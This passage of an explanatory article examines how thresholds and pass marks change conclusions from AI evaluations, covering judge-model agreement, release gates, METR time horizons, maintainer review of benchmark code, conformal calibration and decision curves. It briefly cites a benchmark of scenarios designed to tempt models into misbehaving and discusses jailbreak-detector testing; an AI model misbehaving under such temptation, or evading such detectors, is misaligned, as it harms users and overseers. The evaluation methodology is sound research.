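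They tested the judge on 100 answers from each of 12 public datasets. The reference labels came from language models calibrated against human annotators, so they contain some errors themselves. The measure of agreement was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. With GPT-4o as the judge and the threshold fixed at 0.8, the results included:

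| Dataset | AUROC | Agreement at 0.8 (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| msmarco | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| techqa | 0.802 | 0.393 |
| delucionqa | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| cuad (legal contracts) | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| emanual | 0.630 | 0.040 |

The judge ranks answers about equally well on techqa and delucionqa, but agrees with the labels much less on delucionqa, so 0.8 is probably the wrong threshold there. Changing the threshold might help, as it did for some guard models. On emanual the judge ranks answers poorly, so no threshold would help much. With only 100 answers per dataset, these figures are rough.

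A cheaper judge, GPT-4.1-nano, performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.603 and an MCC of at most 0.17 at any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. This was not apparent from its replies, which were all correctly formatted and included plausible explanations. Zeloni and colleagues therefore require the judge to be tested against human labels from each client's own material before its scores can block a release, and tested again whenever the judge model changes. This seems right, given how much agreement varied between datasets.

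The gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 points below the old one's. It blocks the release if that probability is at least 80%, and sends it to a person for review if the probability is lower but still above a second threshold, the review threshold. Zeloni and colleagues simulated the gate on versions whose true pass rate had fallen by 5 points, using 20 to 200 test cases. A simple rule, which releases any version that scores no more than 3 points below the old one, let through 29.3% to 41.8% of these worse versions. The gate let through 22.2% to 35.1% with a review threshold of 40%, but 29.8% to 43.9% with a threshold of 50%, which is no better than the simple rule. Whether the gate was safer than the simple rule in these simulations therefore depended on the review threshold.

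The stricter setting delays more harmless releases. With 200 test cases, the gate held back 23.8% of versions that had not changed in quality, compared with 17.9% for the simple rule. Suppose a company tests 100 versions, of which 10 are worse and 90 unchanged. The gate would stop about 0.7 more of the worse versions than the simple rule and hold back about five more of the unchanged ones. The gate is worth using if a bad release costs more than seven or eight unnecessary reviews, which is plausible for most businesses. The simulation assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, so it counts only errors from small samples.

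Schultzberg derives a release threshold from past results. A company takes earlier changes that were both scored by the judge and tested in a live trial with users, and estimates how well the judge's verdicts predict the trial results. In an invented example, the company releases a change without a trial if the judged improvement is at least 2.94 points, which keeps the risk of harming the user outcome to 10%. It drops changes with a judged decline of 3.02 points or more, and tests the rest on users. If the uncertainty in the judged improvement doubles, the release threshold rises to 5.18 points.

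Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real experiments with news headlines. The judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The two were almost unrelated, and the release threshold came out at 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have needed a live trial. Even when the method works, a company that releases changes on the judge's verdict alone stops learning whether the verdict still predicts what users do. Schultzberg recommends running live trials on a random sample of those changes.

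### Whether a ranking is enough

One defence of judge-based benchmarks is that they exist to compare models, so it doesn't matter much if the rates change with the threshold. This is a good argument for some uses. On Kumarage and colleagues' scenarios, for example, the answer to whether glm-5 misbehaves less than glm-4.7 is the same at every threshold tested, with a gap of 41 to 56 points. The rates also have no direct meaning outside the test, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the model and the tests leave out the filters and monitoring that usually surround a model in use.

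But a decision to release a model depends on its absolute level of safety. The safest of 11 models may still be too dangerous for some uses, and the least safe may be fine for drafting birthday messages. Requiring each version to be no worse than the last avoids setting an absolute pass mark, but it works poorly for small changes, where uneven judge errors can reverse the result. Small declines can also add up. Zeloni and colleagues' gate allows a drop of up to 3 points, so five successive versions could each lose 2 points and stay within the limit, for a total loss of 10 points.

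For high-stakes decisions, Kumarage and colleagues recommend looking at several thresholds instead of one. A company that does this needs a way to decide when the thresholds disagree. If its limit is misbehaviour in 20% of scenarios, glm-5 passes at a threshold of 0.3 and fails at 0.1. The disagreement comes entirely from responses that scored between the two thresholds. There are about 355 of these according to the rates at each threshold, but at most about 120 according to the main results. A few people could read them all in a week and decide whether the company can accept that behaviour.

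## Estimates of how much work AI can do at different quality standards

The pass mark also affects estimates when people do the grading. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech asked experienced workers to grade AI answers to more than 6,000 kinds of work task. They found that AI did an acceptable job in 60%, 49.7% or 27% of cases, depending on the score they required.

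The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 of these 18,786 tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples. In one, a waiter whose till has failed must write out three bills for a table, with half-price starters and different taxes on food and alcohol. Another, which would take a person about a week, is to design a nine-month leadership programme.

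The researchers had 41 language models answer in 700 words or fewer. Workers with at least six months in the occupation each rated five models' answers to the same example, without being told that AI had written them. The first wave produced 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples. The newest model came out in August 2025, so the results don't cover models released in 2026.

### Three standards and three curves

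Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. A score of 1 to 3 means the answer isn't useful, and 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing. A 7 means it meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 means it is better.

The claim that AI can do most of these tasks is therefore true at a standard of 7 and narrowly false at 8. The share rises to about 90% if answers that need editing also count. None of these percentages is the share of tasks a company could give to AI without reviewing the output, because someone still has to identify the good answers.

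Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve for each standard, with T as the time a person would need for the task:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\log_{10}T)}}$$

The values of a and b are 1.02 and −0.27 for a score of 7 or more, 0.57 and −0.26 for 8 or more, and −0.52 and −0.21 for 9. The paper doesn't name the unit of T, but it must be minutes. The median task takes 2.75 hours, for which the first curve gives 60% if T is in minutes, matching the observed average, and 71% if it is in hours. The curves give these success rates:

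| Time a person needs | Score of 7 or more | Score of 8 or more | Score of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 90 minutes | 62% | 52% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, at every quality standard. Making a task 160 times longer lowers the success rate by 14 points at the lowest standard and 9 at the highest. The standard has a much larger effect. For a 90-minute task, raising the pass mark from 7 to 8 lowers the success rate about as much as making the task 40 times longer.

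The gentle decline is an average over very different kinds of work. In personal care and service jobs, success falls noticeably faster with task length, while about half of the 22 job families had no detectable decline. Legal work had the lowest success rate, 49.8% at a standard of 7.

Mertens and colleagues argue that the 700-word limit would hurt results on long tasks most, so the true decline would be even gentler than the measured one. But the limit could also make the decline look gentler than it is, because a rater who sees a 700-word outline of a week's work can't find the mistakes that would appear in the finished product.

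### What newer models gained

Models released in 2025 did better than earlier ones at all three standards, by a similar amount on short and long tasks. From the fitted coefficients, the gain on a 90-minute task is about 9 percentage points whether the standard is 7, 8 or 9. Large models also did better than small ones at every standard, but their advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. At a standard of 7, it falls from about 9 points on 15-minute tasks to about 6 on 40-hour tasks.

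Whether progress is faster at higher standards depends on how it is measured:

| Standard | Success, all 41 models | Time for the failure rate to halve | Time for feasible task length to double | Projected success in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 60% | 2.2–2.8 years | 2.7 months | 88–97% |
| 8 or more | 49.7% | 2.3–3.1 years | 2.4 months | 85–96% |
| 9 | 27% | 3.2–4.5 years | 1.6 months | 78–91% |

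The paper describes progress as "even faster" at the higher standards, but only the doubling times support that. Failure rates halve more slowly at those standards. Mertens and colleagues themselves warn that the doubling time is a poor measure when the curve is this flat, and they prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. If success hardly depends on task length, a tiny improvement lets a model reach the same success rate on much longer tasks.

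### The projections for 2030

The projections come from a second curve, which Mertens and colleagues fitted to the best models of each period. For a standard of 7, with R as the model's release date in years since January 2023, it is

$$\text{log-odds of success}=0.438-0.308\log_{10}T+0.411R$$

This gives 60% for a 90-minute task in mid-2024, 71% in August 2025 and 94% in January 2030.

In this equation, each year multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. That adds 10 points to a success rate of 50% but only 3 points to one of 90%. The success rate at the lower standard gets close to 100% first and slows down, so the rates at higher standards catch up. This is why the gap in success rates between scores of 7 and 9 shrinks from 33 points in the data to between 6 and 10 in the projections. The narrowing comes mostly from the curve's shape, so it is weak evidence that the difference in quality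 will stop mattering.

The choice of standard would still matter to anyone who has to deal with the failures. A company giving AI 10,000 tasks in 2030 would get between 300 and 1,200 unacceptable answers at a standard of 7, and between 900 and 2,200 at a standard of 9.

The extrapolation assumes that the odds keep growing at the rate observed up to 2025 and that the slope with task length stays the same. The researchers found no significant change in the slope over the period they studied, and an alternative type of curve gave similar projections. They still call the results an upper bound, because growth in computing power and progress in algorithms may slow. New ratings could already test the equation for the first time, since it predicts 81% on a 90-minute task for a leading model released in December 2026.

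The projections also apply only to tasks like those in the survey, which excluded work that requires opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people. The 10% time-saving rule is itself a threshold, and if the tasks it screened out count as work AI can't do, the 60% falls to roughly 38% of all O*NET tasks and the 27% falls to 17%.

### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

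In software, the standard can depend on the type of grader. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a model gets credit if its code change passes automated tests. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the software, may still reject that code change.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 changes written by five models, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

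On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment for the human baseline. Tests overstated success in all three projects, and they still did when METR counted as a success any change that a maintainer rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable. The evidence for a difference in trends is much weaker. Success judged by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than success judged by tests, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

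The stricter standard can also hide progress. Claude 4 Opus did barely better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the maintainers' yes-or-no decisions. But many more of its rejected changes worked and were only badly written, whereas the older model's had more often failed the tests.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't satisfy a maintainer. The models had one attempt each and no feedback, while human programmers usually get to revise their work. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

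Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests are often based on one particular fix and may reject a different, equally valid solution. This seems rarer in the projects METR studied. Maintainers there looked at changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

The MIT study lacks a human baseline, which would have been a useful safeguard. Workers rated only AI answers, so we don't know what share of answers from human colleagues would have scored 7 or more. If that share were 80%, the models' 60% would look considerably better.

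### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, uses a reliability threshold. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each software task takes a human expert, then fits a curve of a model's success rate against that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure for deciding how much work to give an AI agent without review.

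The gap between time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates can be large. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ranking of models can also change with the success rate. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, but o3 and Claude 4 Opus tied for the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes. The 50% estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference between Grok 4 and o3 may not be real.

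With b as the slope of the curve, as in the MIT study, the ratio of the two horizons is

$$\frac{T_{50}}{T_{80}}=10^{\,1.39/|b|}$$

The choice of success rate matters less when the curve of success against task length is steeper. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons differ by a factor of 5.5. On the MIT researchers' much flatter curve, a leading model from August 2025 has an 80% horizon of two to three minutes and a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 hours, far longer than almost any task in their data. For work like that, a time horizon is close to useless, and the success rate at a given task length is more informative.

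When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data in the same way as their own, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as theirs. They found that errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the difference only if the estimates were typically off by a factor of 5.5. They think a likelier reason is that METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. The difference in slope also distorts comparisons of how fast AI is improving. If the odds improved by the same amount each year but the slope were METR's, the MIT doubling time would be 9.5 months instead of 2.7.

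METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. This is expected if the slope stays about the same from one model to the next, because the ratio in the formula is then constant. The growth rate is more sensitive to the choice of tasks than to the success threshold. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, even though the model had not changed. Faster recent growth also makes the MIT projections less reliable as an upper bound.

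Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that their difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time humans need increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in this flat range, where a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot.

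The horizons of newer models are longer and less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Naam, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. If Mythos Preview's curve were as steep as GPT-5's, its 50% horizon would be about 22 hours, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

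Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November 2026, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

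Results from inside AI companies are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Extending a line through those two points gives a 50% success rate at a little over two hours. For an 80% success rate, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The same OpenAI agents could therefore be described as handling two-hour tasks or quarter-hour tasks, depending on the success rate required.

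Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart are badly wrong because they imply an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the area might be up to ten times as fast. The rest is harder to explain because both horizons use the same success rate.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

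Thresholds can also make steady progress look sudden. In 2022 several researchers reported that some abilities appeared abruptly as language models grew. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer has ten parts, each independently right with probability p, and counts only if all ten are right, its chance of success is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, that chance rises from 11% to 35% to 90%, though the model has improved smoothly on each part.

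The MIT study also used thresholds as its standards but found no such jumps. A pass mark on a rating produces a jump only if the success curve is also steep, as it is when one mistake among many dependent steps ruins the result. Mertens and colleagues interpret their slope as a sign of how quickly the number of dependent steps grows with the length of a task.

METR's curves are steep enough for change to feel fairly abrupt. With a curve like GPT-5's, the time horizon must grow about 30-fold for success on a task to rise from 20% to 80%, which takes 1.8 years if horizons double every 131 days. The same rise takes nearly seven years on the MIT trend. A company planning for automation would need to know which kind of curve its work follows, and could find out by grading AI answers to its short and long tasks.

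## How to measure whether a conclusion depends on a threshold

METR published time horizons at two success rates, and Mertens and colleagues graded answers at three standards, so readers can see how much the findings change with the threshold. Most reports give results at one threshold. An analyst who has the scores can calculate results at other thresholds, usually with a spreadsheet, and some of the methods need only a published table. The hypothetical service from the opening section, which receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, is useful for testing these methods because its true error rates follow from two formulas.

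### Sweeping the threshold

A threshold sweep needs a claim that a number can make false. "The filter works well" is no use, but "at least one flag in ten is real" is. The analyst recomputes the number at every threshold that someone might reasonably choose and notes the tipping point, where the claim stops being true. For the invented filter, the results are:

| Claim | Thresholds at which it is true |
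|---|---|
| It catches most attacks | below 3.0 |
| At least one flag in ten is real | 2.5 and above |
| It wrongly flags fewer than 10,000 requests a day | 2.33 and above |
| It catches more attacks than the rival filter | below 2.0 |
| Its precision falls at least fivefold if attacks become ten times rarer | below about 3.5 |

With a threshold of 2.5, an operator can make every claim except the one about the rival. The claim that one flag in ten is real holds at 2.5 but not at 2.4, where one in 12 is real.

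In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) test Laya, a small network that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each listed answer. Their first report consisted of 20 pass-or-fail tests, and they came to see the thresholds, which they had chosen themselves, as its weakest part. The new version gives the range of thresholds over which each verdict holds. One test requires the model to keep 90% of its accuracy when the number of options grows from two to 12. The released model kept 77%, with a 95% interval from 72% to 82%. It fails if the requirement is above 77% and passes if it is 72% or lower, and the result is inconclusive in between. A version they trained further kept 94% and passes at any requirement up to 91%. The released model therefore fails and the further-trained one passes at any requirement from 78% to 91%.

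Some results are much closer to their thresholds. One test measures how well a trend predicts the released model's accuracy with 24 options. The model passes by 0.1 of a point, and Khan and colleagues call that result unsettled. They don't say the same about their check on the test labels, which requires a second AI model to agree with at least 90% of them. The lower end of the interval for agreement is 90.2%, so a requirement of 91% would have made the check inconclusive. The label check matters more because every accuracy figure in the paper depends on the labels.

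Scores from two detectors, like those from two face-search systems, need a common scale before an analyst can sweep one threshold across both. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticize published tests of jailbreak detectors for often leaving out the threshold or tuning it separately for each dataset. They use one threshold for all 16 of their datasets. When they compare their company's detector with a competitor's, they reset their own detector's threshold to match the competitor's published false positive rate. They concede that they choose this threshold on the same examples they then score, which slightly inflates their detector's results.

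A flat sweep can also mislead if it tracks the wrong metric. Goehausen and Sousa picked the threshold with the best F1 on each of five splits of their data, and got thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65. F1 stayed between 98.48% and 98.68% throughout, so the detector looks insensitive to its threshold. But about 73% of their examples are attacks, judging by their baseline figures. With that mix, doubling the false positive rate from 1% to 2% would lower F1 by only about 0.2 points, as much as the spread between the splits. The same increase would add 10,000 false alarms a day in the invented service.

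Sweeps work badly when many cases share the same score, because the error rates jump as the threshold passes that score and may skip the target rate. Franc and colleagues derive an optimal rule that accepts a fixed share of the tied cases at random.

A sweep also does not pick a threshold. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied rules for stopping a model's reasoning early once it seems confident enough in *Conformal Thinking*. They point out that a sweep is enough to compare two stopping rules, but a system in use needs one setting that meets a stated error rate. In their tests, no rule was the most efficient at every error rate, so the best rule depended on the target error rate.

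### How steep the curve is

The slope shows how quickly the numbers move at the threshold in use. If f is the density of benign scores, meaning the height of their curve, and F(τ) is the share of them below the threshold τ, then raising the threshold by a small amount d cuts false alarms by a proportion of roughly

$$\frac{d\,f(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)}$$

For the invented filter and a shift of 0.1, this gives a 24% drop in the false positive rate at a threshold of 2.0 and a 33% drop at 3.0. Both estimates are a little high because the formula ignores the thinning of the curve over the shift, and recomputing the rates gives 21% and 28%. The proportional change is larger at stricter thresholds because a bell curve thins out faster further from its centre. The absolute change is larger at 2.0, where the shift removes about 4,900 false alarms a day, compared with only 380 at 3.0. The shift therefore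 matters more at 3.0 for someone quoting a false positive rate, but more at 2.0 for someone hiring reviewers.

The National Physical Laboratory's face-search results show the same pattern, without the assumption of a bell curve. Between thresholds of 0.70 and 0.75, each increase of 0.01 removed about 17% of the remaining false positives. This rose to 27% between 0.75 and 0.80 and about 40% between 0.80 and 0.85, though the last estimate depends on the eight or so searches that still produced false positives at 0.85.

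To find how many flags a 0.1 rise in the threshold would remove, an operator can count the flags in the log that score less than 0.1 above the current threshold. This doesn't require knowing the density.

The slope also shows how sensitive false alarms are to changes in the model. An update that adds 0.1 to every benign score raises false alarms as much as lowering the threshold by 0.1 would, which is 26% at a threshold of 2.0 and 38% at 3.0. If attack scores also rise by 0.1, AUROC doesn't change. This probably explains part of why Shire and Kim saw updates double false positive rates while barely changing AUROC.

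The slope describes only what happens near the threshold, so an analyst who uses it to predict the effect of moving the threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 will get a badly wrong answer.

### Luck in the calibration data

Two operators who follow the same recipe with different sets of prompts will get different thresholds. The size of this effect has an exact answer, which *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses as its reference point. If an operator puts the threshold at the k-th lowest of n benign scores, the realised false positive rate follows a beta distribution:

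$$\text{FPR}\sim\text{Beta}(n+1-k,\;k)$$

The shape of the score distribution doesn't matter if there are no ties and later prompts come from the same source as the calibration data. With 200 prompts and a 5% target, the threshold is the 190th lowest score, and the realised rate follows a Beta(11, 190) distribution. This has a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so the realised rate will rarely be below 3% or above 9%. Using the 191st lowest score instead lowers the mean to 5.0%.

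Luck therefore cannot explain the jailbreak detectors' failures on real users' prompts. Even MTK's lowest realised rate on ToxicChat is nearly four standard deviations above the mean.

Luck matters much more at strict targets. With 200 calibration prompts and a 1% target, the false-alarm rate averages 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. An operator of the invented service who wanted 10,000 false alarms a day would get 15,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 8,500. The relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of calibration prompts above the threshold. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 such prompts, or a calibration set of 2,000 for a 5% target, 10,000 for 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 examples, and shows that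 with a 90% target, coverage is then typically between 88% and 92%. That works well for a 10% error rate, but at 1%, 1,000 examples leave a relative error of about 30%.

Wang and colleagues drew 50 maths problems at random, chose the most permissive threshold that met the target error rate on those 50, and measured the error on the rest. They repeated this 40 times. The average error was about equal to the target, but many individual runs exceeded the target. Adding a margin to the error measured on the sample, with a larger margin for smaller samples, kept the results below the target.

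For thresholds chosen some other way, such as by the best F1, no formula is available, but the analyst can use resampling. This means drawing a new calibration set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, choosing the threshold again, recomputing the conclusion, and repeating the process about a thousand times. Rafe and Das did this for the decision gates, choosing every threshold again in each of 1,000 rounds. Keeping the threshold fixed and resampling only the test data will understate the uncertainty.

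### Weighing the two errors by their cost

To decide whether 2.5 is a better threshold than 2.0, an analyst has to put the operator's opinion of what each error costs into the calculation. Suppose a missed attack does as much damage as M wrongful blocks. The net benefit of a filter, counted in attacks, is then

$$\text{net benefit}=\text{attacks caught}-\frac{\text{benign requests flagged}}{M}$$

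Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a version of this for medical tests in 2006. They divide by the number of patients and replace 1/M with p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of disease at which a doctor would just decide to treat. An M of 100 corresponds to a p of about 1%. They plot net benefit over a range of p, and the result is called a decision curve. For the invented filter:

| Threshold | M = 20 | M = 100 | M = 1,000 |
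|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2,404 | 266 | 866 |
| 2.0 | −295 | 614 | 819 |
| 2.5 | 381 | 629 | 685 |
| 3.0 | 433 | 487 | 499 |

At a threshold of 2.0, this filter makes 27 false alarms for every attack it catches. An operator who thinks a missed attack is only 20 times as bad as a wrongful block would therefore do better with no filter, which scores zero. At M = 100, the choice between 2.0 and 2.5 hardly matters.

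Decision curves are most useful for choosing between systems. In the sweep, the ranking of the filter and its rival changed at a threshold of 2.0, but the sweep held both at the same threshold, which a buyer has no reason to do. If each runs at its best threshold for a given M, the rival leads by 712 to 651 at M = 100, and the filter leads by 866 to 831 at M = 1,000. They tie at an M of about 300. The buyer therefore needs to know only whether M is above or below 300, and people who disagree about its exact value may well agree on that.

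The method requires a value for M but doesn't include a way to estimate it. It also assumes that every attack is equally bad and that the thousandth wrongful block in a day does as much damage as the first, which is wrong if reviewers start to ignore their alerts. The conclusion depends on the base rate as much as on M. If attacks become half as common, the M needed to justify the same threshold doubles.

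### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods choose the threshold so that an error rate stays under a stated limit. The simplest extends the one-rank adjustment to other kinds of error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, assume a loss for each case that can only fall, or stay the same, as the threshold becomes more cautious. The operator collects n labelled cases, computes the average loss $\hat R(\lambda)$ at each setting λ, and picks the least cautious setting that satisfies

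$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where α is the limit and B is the largest possible loss. In effect, the operator adds one imaginary case with the worst possible result.

Suppose the operator of the invented service wants to miss at most 10% of attacks and has 200 labelled attacks. The rule allows 19 misses among the 200, because (19 + 1)/201 is just under 10%. The resulting threshold is about 1.7. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, and at this threshold the filter wrongly flags about 43,000 requests a day.

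The guarantee also holds only on average, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over the random choice of calibration data as well as over new cases. In the example, the realised miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and just under half of the operators who followed the rule would miss more than 10% of attacks. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found variation when they set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a model misses in bowel images, using 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits, the average share missed was 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

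The rule can fail completely if the loss sometimes rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. The error rate among accepted answers can do that, because a stricter threshold sometimes throws out more right answers than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to such cases. An older alternative is Learn-then-Test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, built on ordinary significance tests:

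1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, take as the hypothesis to reject that its true error rate is above the limit.
3. Calculate how likely the calibration results would be if that hypothesis were true.
4. Reject the hypothesis only if that probability is very low, with a correction for testing many thresholds at once.
5. Use any of the thresholds that survive, normally the one that lets the system decide the most cases.

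With the usual settings, there is at least a 90% chance that every surviving threshold meets the limit. This guarantee is stronger than one that holds only on average, and it is harder to meet. Rafe and Das used a 5% limit and 50 candidates. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, splits the 10% chance of failure equally among the candidates, so each threshold has to pass a test at the 0.2% level. A threshold that accepts 500 calibration decisions then survives only if at most 11 of them (2.2%) are wrong.

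A less conservative correction is to test the thresholds in a fixed order, most promising first, and stop at the first failure. Each test then gets the full 10%, and 18 errors in 500 are acceptable. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this accepted many more thresholds in their experiments. Rafe and Das used the Bonferroni correction, so some of the fall in Jev's share of routing requests, from 93% to 53%, is probably due to the correction and not the guarantee. If the first threshold in the fixed order is very strict, the procedure may stop there because the threshold accepts too few decisions to pass, since even 44 decisions with no errors are too few.

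All these guarantees, like ConformalGuard's, can fail if new cases differ from the calibration data. Suppose a filter has a guaranteed false positive rate of 5%, and a tenth of the traffic then changes to a kind of benign prompt that it always flags. The rate rises to 14.5%, and the operator could not have detected this from the calibration data. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a bound for changed traffic, which adds up the difference between the new traffic and the source of each calibration example. With 200 examples and a difference of 1 percentage point for each, a 5% limit becomes 205%, which is useless because no rate can exceed 100%. The paper also proves that reweighting the examples, which barely helped most of Leong's classifiers, restores the guarantee if the operator knows the exact weights.

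Khan and colleagues used conformal calibration on support tickets to make Laya return a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. On human-resources questions, the version they had trained further included the right answer only 84% of the time. The released model included it 98.6% of the time, but its sets contained 5.9 of the 12 options on average, too many to be of much help. After recalibration on 60 human-resources questions, the figures were 87.5% and 92.1%, both close enough to 90% that chance could explain the difference with so few examples.

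A threshold can still meet its target when the traffic changes. Wang and colleagues set thresholds on maths competition problems and applied them to science questions, then did the reverse, and the thresholds with the extra margin met the target both ways. Going from short problems to long ones caused more trouble, mainly for the threshold at which the model gives up on a problem. Operators can't tell in advance whether a threshold will still meet its target, so they need to check the guarantee against labelled samples of new traffic.

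### Changing several choices at once

A conclusion usually depends on several choices that can interact, so Kang and colleagues' check of 27 combinations is a good example to follow. The general method, which social scientists call a multiverse analysis, is to list every choice that somebody could have defended in advance, run all the combinations, and see which choices reverse the conclusion.

Suppose an operator is testing the claim that at least one in ten flagged requests is harmful. Thresholds of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 are all defensible, the share of harmful requests could be 0.05%, 0.1% or 0.2%, and the operator could buy either of two filters. The claim holds in 10 of the 18 combinations. It fails in all six with a threshold of 2.0 and holds in all six with a threshold of 3.0. At 2.5, it fails only when the share of harmful requests is 0.05%. The choice of filter never changes the result.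 The operator should therefore choose the threshold first and, if it is 2.5, find out how common harmful requests are before comparing filters.

The count of 10 out of 18 means little by itself. If the analyst had also included thresholds of 3.5 and 4.0, the claim would have held in 22 combinations out of 30, which sounds better even though the filter is the same. The analyst should therefore fix the list of thresholds before seeing results. Khan and colleagues printed a reason beside each of their thresholds, and admitted that 90% is a round number, so a reader who disagrees can look up what a different choice would do.

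Running every combination can't reveal an error that all of them share. If the labels are wrong or the test prompts are unlike real ones, the conclusion may hold in every combination and still be false.

### Reading the cases near the threshold

The methods so far rely on labelled examples, which may be old or unrepresentative. An operator can also take a random sample of current cases that score just above and just below the threshold, and have people judge them without seeing the scores. These are the cases whose treatment a small change in the threshold would reverse, so the judgments show directly what the change would achieve.

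At a threshold of 2.0, one flag in 28 in the invented service is a real attack, but that average includes high-scoring attacks that the filter would catch at almost any threshold. Between 1.9 and 2.1 there are about 10,800 benign requests and 48 attacks, or one attack in 225 cases. An operator who lowers the threshold slightly therefore wrongly blocks more than 220 requests for each extra attack caught, about eight times what the average suggests. This figure is also the M at which 2.0 is the best threshold. Reviewing cases near the threshold therefore measures the trade-off the operator has accepted, perhaps unknowingly, and doesn't require assuming that scores follow bell curves.

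Reading a random sample of 2,000 cases from that band would take one person most of a working week, at a minute per case. The sample would contain only about nine attacks, so the true exchange rate could still be anywhere from about 120 to 490. The method requires much less reading where the two kinds of case are closer to equal in number, as they may be among the searches that scored between the police's two face-search thresholds.

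Reviewers also need to see cases below the threshold, which nobody looks at otherwise, but their review covers only near misses. At a threshold of 2.0, the filter lets 159 attacks a day through, of which 23 score between 1.9 and 2.0. The other 136 are spread among about 970,000 benign requests, and a random sample small enough to review won't find many of them. Operators can learn about those by sending known attacks through the live system or from reports of harm.

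### What a report should state

A report that bases a conclusion on a threshold should give the reader enough to redo the main checks. For the invented filter, that would be:

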